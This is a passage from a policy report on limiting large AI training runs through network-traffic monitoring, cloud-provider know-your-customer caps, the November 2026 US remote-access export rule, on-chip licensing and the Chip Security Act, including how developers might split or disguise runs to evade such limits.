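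Even a classifier with 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms if large training runs were rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs are large training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false. An investigator could use the alarms to decide which jobs to examine, but automatic shutdowns would mostly stop jobs that weren't large training runs.

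The tests also involved operators who weren't trying to hide anything. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a developer could split the work among several data centers or add irrelevant computation to confuse a classifier. Ansari found no systematic tests against deliberate evasion and reports that accuracy falls when training is spread across providers.

### Training with little communication

Both limits and traffic monitoring are based on the assumption that the groups exchange updates at every step. But each group can train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before combining its changes with the others'. The combined update is about the same size as before, so exchanging it every 500 steps cuts total traffic by a factor of about 500.

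The table shows how long the 10²⁶ FLOP run would take on the 390 groups under two limits on each group's outgoing traffic. It assumes that the chips wait during each exchange and that training in separate groups doesn't harm the model.

| Exchange of updates | Ceiling of 1 GB per second | Ceiling of 10 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | About 8 years | About 790 years |
| Every 100 steps | 58 days | About 8 years |
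| Every 500 steps | 35 days | 20 months |

With an exchange every 500 steps, the 1 GB ceiling would delay the run by only six days. Each group's traffic would average less than 200 MB per second, and an inspector could mistake it for routine backups.

Ansari reported in April 2026 that startups had used this approach to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The startup Prime Intellect finished a model of that size, INTELLECT-1, in late 2024 using machines on three continents. The company reported that training used about 400 times less communication than conventional training would have needed, and that the machines were computing 83% to 96% of the time.

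INTELLECT-1 is limited evidence against fixed sets because it used at most 112 GPUs at once, which would all fit inside one permitted group of 256. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, its 1 trillion tokens required about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European Union's threshold. The run showed that slow links can support useful training, but it didn't connect hundreds of full groups to train a much larger model. Copies of a model that train separately also diverge, and combining their changes without losing quality may get harder as the number of copies grows.

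Still, a regulator couldn't count on the technique staying small. O'Gara and colleagues see strong interest among AI developers in combining clusters in different places, and those developers have lawful reasons to improve the methods. Al Ramiah and colleagues include fixed sets in their plan for pausing dangerous training but warn, in a passage quoted by Ansari, that the measure's "long-term utility is increasingly questionable."

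Regulators could respond by lowering the ceiling. At 10 MB per second, the run in the table would take 20 months even with an exchange every 500 steps, while a text service could still answer its users. But the operator could exchange updates less often or compress them. Using four bits per parameter instead of 16 would shorten the run from 20 months to about six. A very low ceiling would also make it slow to save large files outside the group.

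Making the groups smaller would restrict training through memory, because each group has to hold a full copy of the model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, since the chips store working values as well as the parameters, so a trillion-parameter model needs about 16,000 GB. A group of 256 H100s, with 80 GB each, has about 20,000 GB, but a group of 64 has only about 5,000 GB. With groups of 64, the operator would have to split the model between groups, which would bring back the heavy traffic within every step. For inference, the same model might need only 1,000 GB and would still fit in one group.

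This limit would weaken as chips gained memory or developers moved more of the working values into cheaper storage. It would also burden lawful developers of mid-sized models, who would have to seek permission to connect larger groups of chips.

O'Gara and colleagues raise the possibility of governing several clusters as one system, even if they are in different countries. A regulator would then have to find out which sites, possibly with different owners, were contributing to the same model. More companies would come under supervision, including many with no part in training that model, and O'Gara and colleagues expect this to increase privacy concerns.

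## Monitoring and limits applied by cloud providers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested that companies renting out AI chips take on duties like those of banks, which must check who holds an account and report suspicious activity under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. They asked the US government to set a compute threshold that could change over time, tell providers which records to keep and which customers to report, build its capacity to run the scheme, and persuade other countries to adopt compatible rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and several colleagues, examined whether providers could carry out such duties in practice, including how they could verify identities, classify workloads and account for the compute each customer uses.

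### From an invoice to a cap

A provider cap takes five steps:

1. The provider identifies the customer and, ideally, whoever owns or controls it.
2. It records the number and type of chips the customer rents, and for how long.
3. It converts the chip-hours into the largest number of FLOP the chips could have done.
4. It compares the result with a threshold.
5. If the result is too high, it reports the customer, refuses to supply more chips, or suspends the account.

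Suppose a provider has this record for an invented customer:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Customer** | Example Labs |
| **Chips** | 4,096 H100s |
| **Period** | June 1 to August 29 (90 days) |
| **Chip-hours** | 4,096 × 90 × 24 = 8,847,360 |
| **Charge** | $22.1 million, at $2.50 per chip-hour |

The conversion is:

**upper bound on FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak rate**

An H100's peak rate is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in FP16 and twice that in FP8. A cloud provider's invoice doesn't show which number format the customer used or how busy the chips were, so the same invoice could correspond to very different amounts of computation.

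| Assumption | Compute over 90 days | When the account passes 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 at peak rate | 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Day 15 |
| FP16 at peak rate | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Day 29 |
| FP16 at 40% utilization | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Day 72 |
| FP16 at 25% utilization | 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Never |

Only the first row is a true upper bound. If Example Labs trained in FP16 at 25% utilization, about the average that Pedersen and colleagues measured on real training jobs, the upper bound would be eight times the work it actually did. A provider that suspended accounts automatically on the upper bound would suspend Example Labs in its third week, although its run would never have reached the threshold. It would be fairer for the provider to first ask the customer for its utilization records, then suspend the account if the customer refused or the records showed a run that was too large.

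Large customers often reserve their chips in advance, which lets the provider do this arithmetic before the run starts. The provider can then prevent the run by refusing the reservation, whereas suspending the account on day 72 would leave the customer with a partly trained model. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare these two kinds of enforcement to withholding tax from wages and collecting it later.

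The threshold can apply to total computation or to its rate. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible ceiling on a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP/s as a threshold for a cluster's capacity. Example Labs' 4,096 chips have a combined FP16 peak of about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, only 4% of the capacity threshold, yet they could exceed the training ceiling within a month. The quotas that cloud companies set on how many chips an account can use at once also limit only the rate. To cap the total, the provider also has to limit how long the customer can run the chips.

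Either kind of threshold needs regular revision, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an expert panel that would lower the threshold when a new model matched earlier ones on a broad set of tests but took less compute to train.

### What a provider can see

A cloud provider's billing department doesn't need to know what a customer does with the chips. Other departments collect more information to keep the machines running, but none of the records is complete.

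| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity and payment** | Who signed the contract and who pays | Who controls the customer, or who else uses the account |
| **Chip type and number** | The highest rate of computing | Whether the chips are working on one job |
| **Duration** | The most computing the account could have done | How busy the chips were |
| **Power** | Roughly how hard the machines are working | The number format and the purpose |
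| **Network use** | How much data the machines exchange | What the data contains |

Providers usually don't inspect a customer's code or training data, and often know the purpose of the work only from what the customer tells them. A provider that runs the training software for a customer will know more than one that rents out bare machines. Customers have good reason to keep their work private, because some of the largest cloud companies develop AI models themselves, and a startup that rents their chips may be handing its software to a competitor.

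Cloud providers that can't see a customer's code have difficulty telling training from inference. A chatbot company that used 4,096 H100s to answer its users for 90 days would get the same invoice as Example Labs. Power and traffic patterns can help when customers aren't trying to hide anything, but the classifiers discussed earlier would raise many false alarms. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the chips spend much of the training run on inference, generating large numbers of answers so that the model can learn from the ones that score well.

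A regulator could avoid having to distinguish training from inference by counting all computing, but then a popular chatbot would pass the threshold just by having a lot of users. If the regulator exempted inference, developers would have an incentive to mislabel their training runs as inference. A compromise is to have customers declare what they are doing, and to investigate when the declaration doesn't fit the usage pattern. Customers who disguise their usage to match a false declaration would be harder to catch.

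### Splitting the work

A customer can try to stay under a cap by opening several accounts or using several providers. Jennifer Tang and Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describe a working group's discussion of this problem in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Several members thought that if a developer could divide a job among about ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it.

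If the intended limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁵ FLOP per account. Example Labs would have been well below the original limit under every assumption in the table, but it would now probably have to explain its usage, only because that usage resembled a tenth of another customer's training run.

Shared reporting would let the regulator keep the higher limit. Each provider would report every account above a low threshold, and the regulator would add up the chip-hours used by accounts with the same beneficial owner, meaning the person or company that ultimately owns or controls them. If Example Labs had divided its 8.85 million chip-hours among three subsidiaries at two providers, neither provider would know the total, but a regulator with the ownership records could calculate it.

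Ownership records are the weak point, because a developer could use companies whose registered owners were friends, employees or paid stand-ins. Providers could look for other signs that accounts belong together, such as the patterns Tang and Tran list in how customers coordinate their jobs, when they log in, and how they pay. But two unrelated startups might use the same software and work the same hours, so these signals would produce false matches.

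Splitting a run also makes training technically harder. The sites must train with little communication between them, using the methods described earlier, and a developer that can't do this has to keep most of its chips in one place.

Resellers create a similar gap without any splitting. If a reseller rents 4,096 chips and rents them out again, the cloud company's invoice names the reseller, whether it has 40 small customers or one large one. The cloud company could require the reseller to identify its customers and report their usage, but it would be relying on a business that earns more when it checks its customers less. Tang and Tran note reports that actors linked to China have hidden behind intermediaries in places with lax cloud rules.

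### Owned data centers and foreign providers

A developer that owns its data centers has no provider to check its identity or suspend its account. A regulator could require the developer to keep the same records as a cloud company, but the developer's own employees would count the chip-hours. Outside evidence would make their reports harder to falsify. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. The number of chips imported gives officials an upper bound on a site's computing even without an invoice. If the developer exceeds a limit, however, there is no provider to cut off its access, so officials must rely on a court order, cutting its power, or a license check in the chips.

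Foreign providers can suspend accounts, but they may be outside the regulator's jurisdiction. The United States can still influence them through the chips they buy. Tang and Tran's working group generally thought it "quite doable" to make exports conditional on screened users, approved locations and auditable records. The group thought data centers inside the United States were harder to regulate, because foreign customers can use the chips remotely without anyone exporting them.

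Tang and Tran also warn that closing one route can increase demand for another. If renting becomes difficult, companies may buy or smuggle chips instead. If only US companies face strict rules, their customers may move to foreign competitors. Conditions on US exports do not affect a provider that uses chips outside US control, although such chips may be slower or harder to get.

### How US law came to cover rented chips

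According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), cloud companies planned their compliance for nearly 20 years on the understanding that renting out computing power was not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told them that they weren't sending the user any goods, software or technology. It therefore seemed that a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could rent one in another country.

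National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. In October 2023, BIS prohibited unlicensed exports to other countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but didn't say explicitly whether this included chips that the entity only rented.

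The Shanghai startup INF Tech reportedly gained access to about 2,300 restricted NVIDIA chips by renting servers in Indonesia. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, values the deal at up to $100 million and says the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer.

**Customer identification.** In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure foreign resellers did the same. Companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was similar to Egan and Heim's but covered only foreign customers. The identity checks were based on an older executive order on cybersecurity, and the reporting requirement on a 2023 order that President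 Trump revoked in January 2025. The department had not issued a final rule by then.

**Country allocations.** BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three tiers. In the first tier, the United States' 18 closest partners faced almost no restrictions. Most of the world was in the middle tier, where caps could rise if providers met security and reporting standards or if their governments reached an agreement with the United States. Countries under US arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, could get no advanced chips.

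The rule measured each allocation in total processing performance (TPP), the chip score introduced in October 2023. Exporters had to add up the TPP of all the chips in an application, separately for each country, according to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile. An H100 scores about 16,000, so a shipment of 10,000 H100s would have used about 160 million TPP of the importing country's allocation.

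Large cloud companies from first-tier countries could get permission to build beyond the caps, but had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in those countries. BIS wrote this limit into its conditions for approved companies as a 25% ceiling on what they could install elsewhere. These limits applied to the chips a company owned, not to how much customers used them.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, but parts of the rule were still in the regulations in August 2026. The formal withdrawal came in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the withdrawal removed the country tiers, the controls on exporting trained models, and the special authorization for data centers.

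The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to require export licenses for the remote use of controlled chips, and to punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS acted on its own in November. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

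**Conditions on exported chips.** The day after the House vote, BIS began considering exports of NVIDIA's H200 to China case by case. The H200 is a more powerful relative of the H100. Tang and Tran explain that a company applying for an export license must disclose who will use the chips remotely and prevent anyone else from accessing them. They doubt that the United States can verify this once the chips are in China.

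### The rule in force since November 2026

BIS's interim final rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing export controls through data centers in third countries. An exporter now needs a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

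According to The Vanguard USA, the threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s. At 40% utilization, 750 H100s would take about a year to do 10²⁵ FLOP. INF Tech's chips were newer and faster than the H100, but even at the H100's score, 2,300 of them would total about 37 million TPP, three times the threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and says the Diffusion Rule allowed small orders of more than twice that size without an export license.

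The limit is on capacity, so the data center doesn't have to convert chip-hours into FLOP. A customer can run chips for as long as it likes below the limit but can't exceed it, even for only a week.

The rule deals with several of the ways around a provider cap:

- **Split accounts.** WilmerHale explains that BIS counts all the access that the restricted companies receive at a data center, so dividing the chips among several of them doesn't help.
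- **Split sites.** Data centers that share resources and workloads as a unified whole count as one.
- **Resellers and subsidiaries.** National Law Review says the limit includes computing power provided through an intermediary, and that BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data center's checks on who owns its customers.
- **Changes after the sale.** If a data center starts renting chips it already has to a restricted company and goes over the limit, the change itself requires BIS authorization.

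If a foreign data center can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the violation, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking about them.

Independent data centers remain a possible gap. A company could stay below the limit at each site by renting 700 H100s from each of ten data centers with different owners. Together, the 7,000 chips would do 10²⁵ FLOP in about 41 days. This would break the rule if BIS decided that the customer's own training software linked the sites, but the operators might not know about one another. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recommends that companies comment on how the rule adds up computing power, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

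The rule covers both training and inference, which mostly avoids the need to distinguish them. It exempts "commercial recommender systems," which rank or suggest products and content for users, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The chips must do nothing else for the restricted companies, and the systems can't generate new content. A provider that doesn't inspect its customers' code will struggle to confirm either condition.

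Data centers that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get an export license if they want to continue. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS seems to have the 12 million TPP threshold in mind.

WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, and then issued the rule without one. BIS now maintains that some of these rental arrangements have been illegal since October 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about past arrangements contestable, and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along.

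The same rule requires export licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies.

These measures don't cap AI training in general. A company based in California or Paris can rent as many chips as it can afford, and the rule doesn't limit the size of its models.

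### Speed, cost and privacy

Tang and Tran note that cloud companies can, in principle, reduce or revoke a customer's access in real time. Even a provider that took an hour to suspend a large cluster would stop it as quickly as hourly on-chip licenses could, and would not need millions of license renewals a day.

Unlike a licensed chip, though, a cloud account keeps working until somebody suspends it. This protects customers from a lost connection or a broken license server. It also means that a provider can defeat the cap by doing nothing, and it has a financial incentive to delay when a large customer spends millions of dollars.

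Suspension may also interrupt a training run without ending it. A customer that has downloaded its last checkpoint can continue the run on another company's chips. To prevent this, providers would have to tell one another about suspensions, or a regulator would have to tell them.

Action is much slower when the provider itself is the suspect. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, and US authorities suspect it of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for records in May 2025. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, but this didn't disable the chips Megaspeed already had, and the investigation was still going on in November 2026.

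A wrongful suspension can do as much damage as a faulty license check, especially if the customer's chips are running a service for the public. A provider could limit the harm by first refusing additional chips and giving the customer a few days to respond, but an actual violator could keep using their existing chips during those days.

Most of the cost of a provider cap comes from checking customers and keeping records. A $10,000 investigation of Example Labs' ownership would add less than 0.05% to its $22.1 million bill. The same investigation would cost far more than a student's entire project, which is one reason to exempt small accounts. Suppliers may also lose sales. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* relays reports that NVIDIA will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. That test depends on the share of GPUs, not the number, so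 a buyer with 100,000 GPUs could rent 49,000 to Chinese companies and still pass, although it would be far over the limit in the November rule.

The effect on privacy depends on how much information a regulator requires beyond billing records. A provider already has the customer's name, chip-hours and payment details, and could report only the totals above a threshold. Detecting customers who split their use across accounts takes much more information about many more people. Tang and Tran expect most of this burden to fall on lawful users, such as academics and startups, and say providers may need clearer limits on what they collect, how long they keep it, who can read it and what they can use it for. Some members of their working group thought a well-chosen threshold would rarely affect ordinary customers, because the largest training runs use orders of magnitude more compute than typical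 research or business. That is true of a high threshold, but the tenfold reduction other members suggested would cover more of those customers.

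## Who would issue licenses, and what law and industry have done

A cloud company can suspend a customer because it controls the machines. With on-chip licensing, one party can own the chips while another holds the key for signing the licenses that keep them running. The key holder could stop a smuggler, a dangerous training run, a commercial rival or a political critic in the same way, by declining to sign the next license.

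### Four possible issuers

**The chip maker** would need the least preparation, because it already signs the firmware and has a record of who first bought each chip. Since it makes its money by selling chips, it would hesitate to cut off a large customer unless a government forced it to. It could also abuse its control over licenses for profit. A fee of 10 cents per chip-hour on the example cluster of 100,000 chips would bring in about $88 million a year, and the owner couldn't get licenses anywhere else. The maker could also stop renewing licenses for old chips to sell new ones. It could learn from license requests how fast each customer was growing and use that to set prices.

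**A national regulator** has the opposite bias and may refuse licenses too often, because officials take the blame if a smuggled chip turns up in a weapons laboratory but lose nothing when a lawful data center sits idle. The regulator would learn which chips an operator has and, if it asked for attestations, how much the operator uses them. It could also refuse licenses for political ends. Refusing renewals would stop data centers that a foreign country had paid for years earlier, whereas an export ban affects only future shipments.

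**Requiring several states to sign licenses** would make it harder for any one government to license its own chips in secret. Each state would want strict limits on the others and generous ones for itself. The number of signatures required would determine whether a single state could block a license. Signers would also want to check one another's requests, which could give a rival government a list of a country's chips. Petrie's random nonces would hide the chips' identities from the signers, but smuggled chips could then get licenses too.

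**The owner** could hold the key to protect its chips from theft. Stolen chips would soon stop working, and outsiders would learn nothing about the owner's business. But a company that issues its own licenses can't use them to prove its restraint to others. An owner that rents out its chips could still abuse the key by threatening to stop a tenant's work during a dispute. The manufacturer would also need a secure way to transfer control when the owner sold a chip.

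The same chip could require one license from its owner and another from a regulator. This would protect against theft and let the regulator enforce the law, but either party could stop the chip by mistake.

### What licensing could achieve

Licensing would reduce the value of stolen and smuggled chips. In the Malaysian case described earlier, a smuggler diverted 2,400 chips to China. At the rates used in this report's examples, those chips could do 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months. If licenses lasted a week and the smuggler had none stored, the chips would do less than 6% of that before they stopped. The issuer wouldn't need to find the chips, but it would need a way to recognize their renewal requests as illegitimate.

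Licensing might also allow sales that a government would otherwise forbid, because it could stop renewing the license of a buyer who broke the terms. Supporters of the US Chip Security Act make a similar argument for checking chips' locations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill would let the United States spread its AI technology abroad with more confidence about who receives it. A June 2026 version of the bill, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would ask the Commerce Department whether to relax export controls for chips with security mechanisms. Neither document guarantees that sales would increase, and a chip is worth less to a buyer if a foreign government can stop it from working.

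The third use is to stop work in an emergency. If a model proved dangerous during training, an issuer could halt every licensed chip, including those whose operators refused to cooperate. The halt would take effect only after the cutoff delay, and older chips without a license check would keep running.

### Objections and replies

The main political objection is that a state could use licenses to coerce companies and other countries. Published criteria, a right of appeal and shared signing would make arbitrary refusals harder. A country could also insist on a reserve of licenses to keep its data centers running during a dispute. However, a 90-day reserve would let the example cluster do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP after a cutoff, more than many proposed limits on a whole training run. A reserve large enough to protect a buyer from coercion would therefore remove most of the issuer's power to act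 in an emergency.

Critics also fear surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers this objection to Plan A, a July 2026 proposal for a US–China agreement on AI. It compares the plan's chip rules to US rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, but most people never notice. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, guesses that similar rules would raise chip prices by a few percent and make the chip industry one of the most heavily regulated in the country.

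Plan A would mainly regulate specialized AI chips. Alexander cites its estimate that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. His comparison with medicines inspection works well for registering and inspecting chips, but less well for licensing them, because a medicines inspector has no device that lets a foreign government stop the factory's machines. The amount of surveillance depends on the design, since a license request can contain as little as a chip's identity or as much as a detailed record of its work.

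Licensing would also create a new target for attackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises this danger even for location checks. Petrie's design partly addresses it, because a chip that stops when its allowance runs out doesn't need to accept an "off" command that a hacker could send. But an attacker could still shut down the issuer or steal its key.

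The commercial objection is that buyers would choose chips without a license check. NVIDIA has little left to lose from sales of its most advanced products in China, since its revenue from Chinese data centers is close to zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The greater risk is in countries where NVIDIA sells freely and Chinese suppliers may eventually compete. One reply is to apply the same rule to every manufacturer, but that requires cooperation from other manufacturers' home countries. Huizenga's text offers a weaker remedy, under which the Commerce Department would assess foreign competition every year and could waive the rules if they put US companies at too great a disadvantage.

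### How far the Clipper chip is a precedent

Opponents of built-in controls often cite the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls, but two government agencies each held part of a key that would let investigators with legal authority listen in. Each call carried a data field that investigators needed to recover the call's encryption key. The receiving chip checked this field and did not decrypt the call if the check failed.

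The check was only 16 bits long. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random fields until one passed. Each attempt had a one-in-65,536 chance, so a computer could find a suitable field in under an hour. The user could then make an encrypted call that the government couldn't decode. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law describes the flaw as allowing unauthorized access through the backdoor, which is the opposite of what Blaze's attack did.

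A chip license doesn't create the same threat to privacy, because the chip needs only the issuer's public key, which doesn't let anyone read the operator's data. A thief could use a stolen license key to run chips without permission, whereas stolen Clipper keys could have been used to listen to private calls.

Blaze's attack is a closer precedent for tampering because he satisfied the check while defeating its purpose, as an operator with unlicensed chips would try to do. Petrie's licenses use full digital signatures, which nobody can guess in an hour, but an attacker might find a different weakness. Clipper's encryption method was also secret, which limited outside review. That supports Petrie's call for independent testing before manufacturers build a license check into millions of chips.

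The commercial lesson is less clear. The Center notes that only one commercial phone ever included Clipper. Phone buyers could do without it or use other encryption, but companies training large AI models have few alternative suppliers. These companies might accept a control that phone buyers rejected, at least until another manufacturer offered comparable chips.

### Finding a chip and stopping it

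A location check shows where a chip is, or at least where it isn't. In one method, a trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a private key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. If a chip were moved from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing, more than 4,000 kilometers away, its reply would take at least 40 milliseconds to reach a server in Kuala Lumpur. The operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The check fails if someone extracts the private key and puts it on another device in Kuala Lumpur.

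The chip keeps working whatever the result of the location check. If it fails the check or stops replying, officials can investigate the buyer and block the buyer's next order, but the smuggler still has the chip. A license check can stop the chip even if no one knows where it is. Some proposals combine the two, either by making license renewal depend on the chip's location or by geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.

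### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the closest the United States has come to requiring security mechanisms on exported AI chips, but its main purpose is to find diverted chips. The original version (Office of Representative Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have required location verification within 180 days of becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*.

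The revised bill no longer requires every exported chip to report its location. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists site audits and legal attestations as alternatives to location trackers. It estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees, costing $12 million through 2031. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, compares the deadlines and objects to the delays. The table also includes Huizenga's June text.

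| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First mechanisms required** | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| **Reports of suspected diversion** | Required within 180 days | Required by a rule due within one year | Optional part of a rule due within one year |
| **First study of stronger mechanisms** | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| **Stronger mechanisms** | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

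In the June text, a "chip security mechanism" can be a periodic audit, an attestation from a trusted company that it still controls its chips, a location check as described above, or another method that the Commerce Department finds reliable. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Rehman points out that "periodic" audits don't have to be unannounced, so an operator might have time to hide missing chips or bring in borrowed ones.

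The bill also states that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." A license check that halts the chip would be one such mechanism. The bill doesn't prohibit these mechanisms, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged. The later studies would also have to cover ways to prevent "unauthorized use," which could include licensing.

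Other limits would keep the bill from capping AI training in general. It wouldn't apply to chips in the United States, and the department couldn't use it to require physical hardware changes for location checks. If the bill became law in late December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due in December 2027. Stronger ones might not become mandatory until about the end of 2030.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. According to a July report reproduced in the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), senators planned to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. By November, the Senate version included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final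 package, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Her unnamed sources said the bill had changed little, but the final text wasn't public. Both chambers still had to pass the package, though they have passed the annual defense bill every year for the past half century.

### NVIDIA's position

NVIDIA has consistently opposed building an off-switch into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that NVIDIA's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. He cited the Clipper chip and argued that such controls would help hackers and damage trust in US technology. He didn't object to features for finding or erasing a lost phone, because those are optional software under the user's control. That standard would rule out a license check controlled by a regulator, though it might allow one that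 only the owner controlled.

NVIDIA's position on location software has changed more. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" during technical discussions. They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

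On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The company said it aimed to help "combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software would let NVIDIA verify the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that NVIDIA also plans physical inspections after delivery.

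The announcement shows that NVIDIA considers location software practical for at least some customers. It is much weaker evidence that the software could withstand a determined smuggler, who could remove it or disconnect the chips. A chip that stops reporting may still prompt an inspection, but NVIDIA hasn't disclosed what penalties a customer would face. The announcement also doesn't include a way for NVIDIA to stop a missing chip from working.

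### China's response

China's government reacted to the prospect of such controls before any US law required them. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the H20 chips it sold in China. In its notice, the regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking on exported chips and claims by unnamed US experts that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. The regulator told NVIDIA to explain the risks and provide evidence. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

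The notice treated tracking and remote shutdown as parts of the same security problem, although US lawmakers had proposed only tracking. Chinese officials are therefore unlikely to be reassured by a promise that a US-controlled mechanism would only report a chip's location. China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, so the notice may have served industrial policy as well as security. Either way, it supports the objection that a license under US control would be hard to sell in China.

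### Licenses in treaties and pauses

A treaty could reduce that distrust by giving China and the United States equal control, but it would need a way to check compliance. Proposals for limiting or pausing AI development differ in how much they rely on the chips themselves.

*Keep the Future Human* proposes phasing in Aguirre's caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running a model. The US government would first ask companies to stop larger training runs, then require them to register any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Chip makers would add the remote permission system described earlier for large, fast-linked clusters. The United States, China and other chipmaking countries would then create an international agency to which the hardware would report directly. The agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved, or raise it if developers could prove their systems safe.

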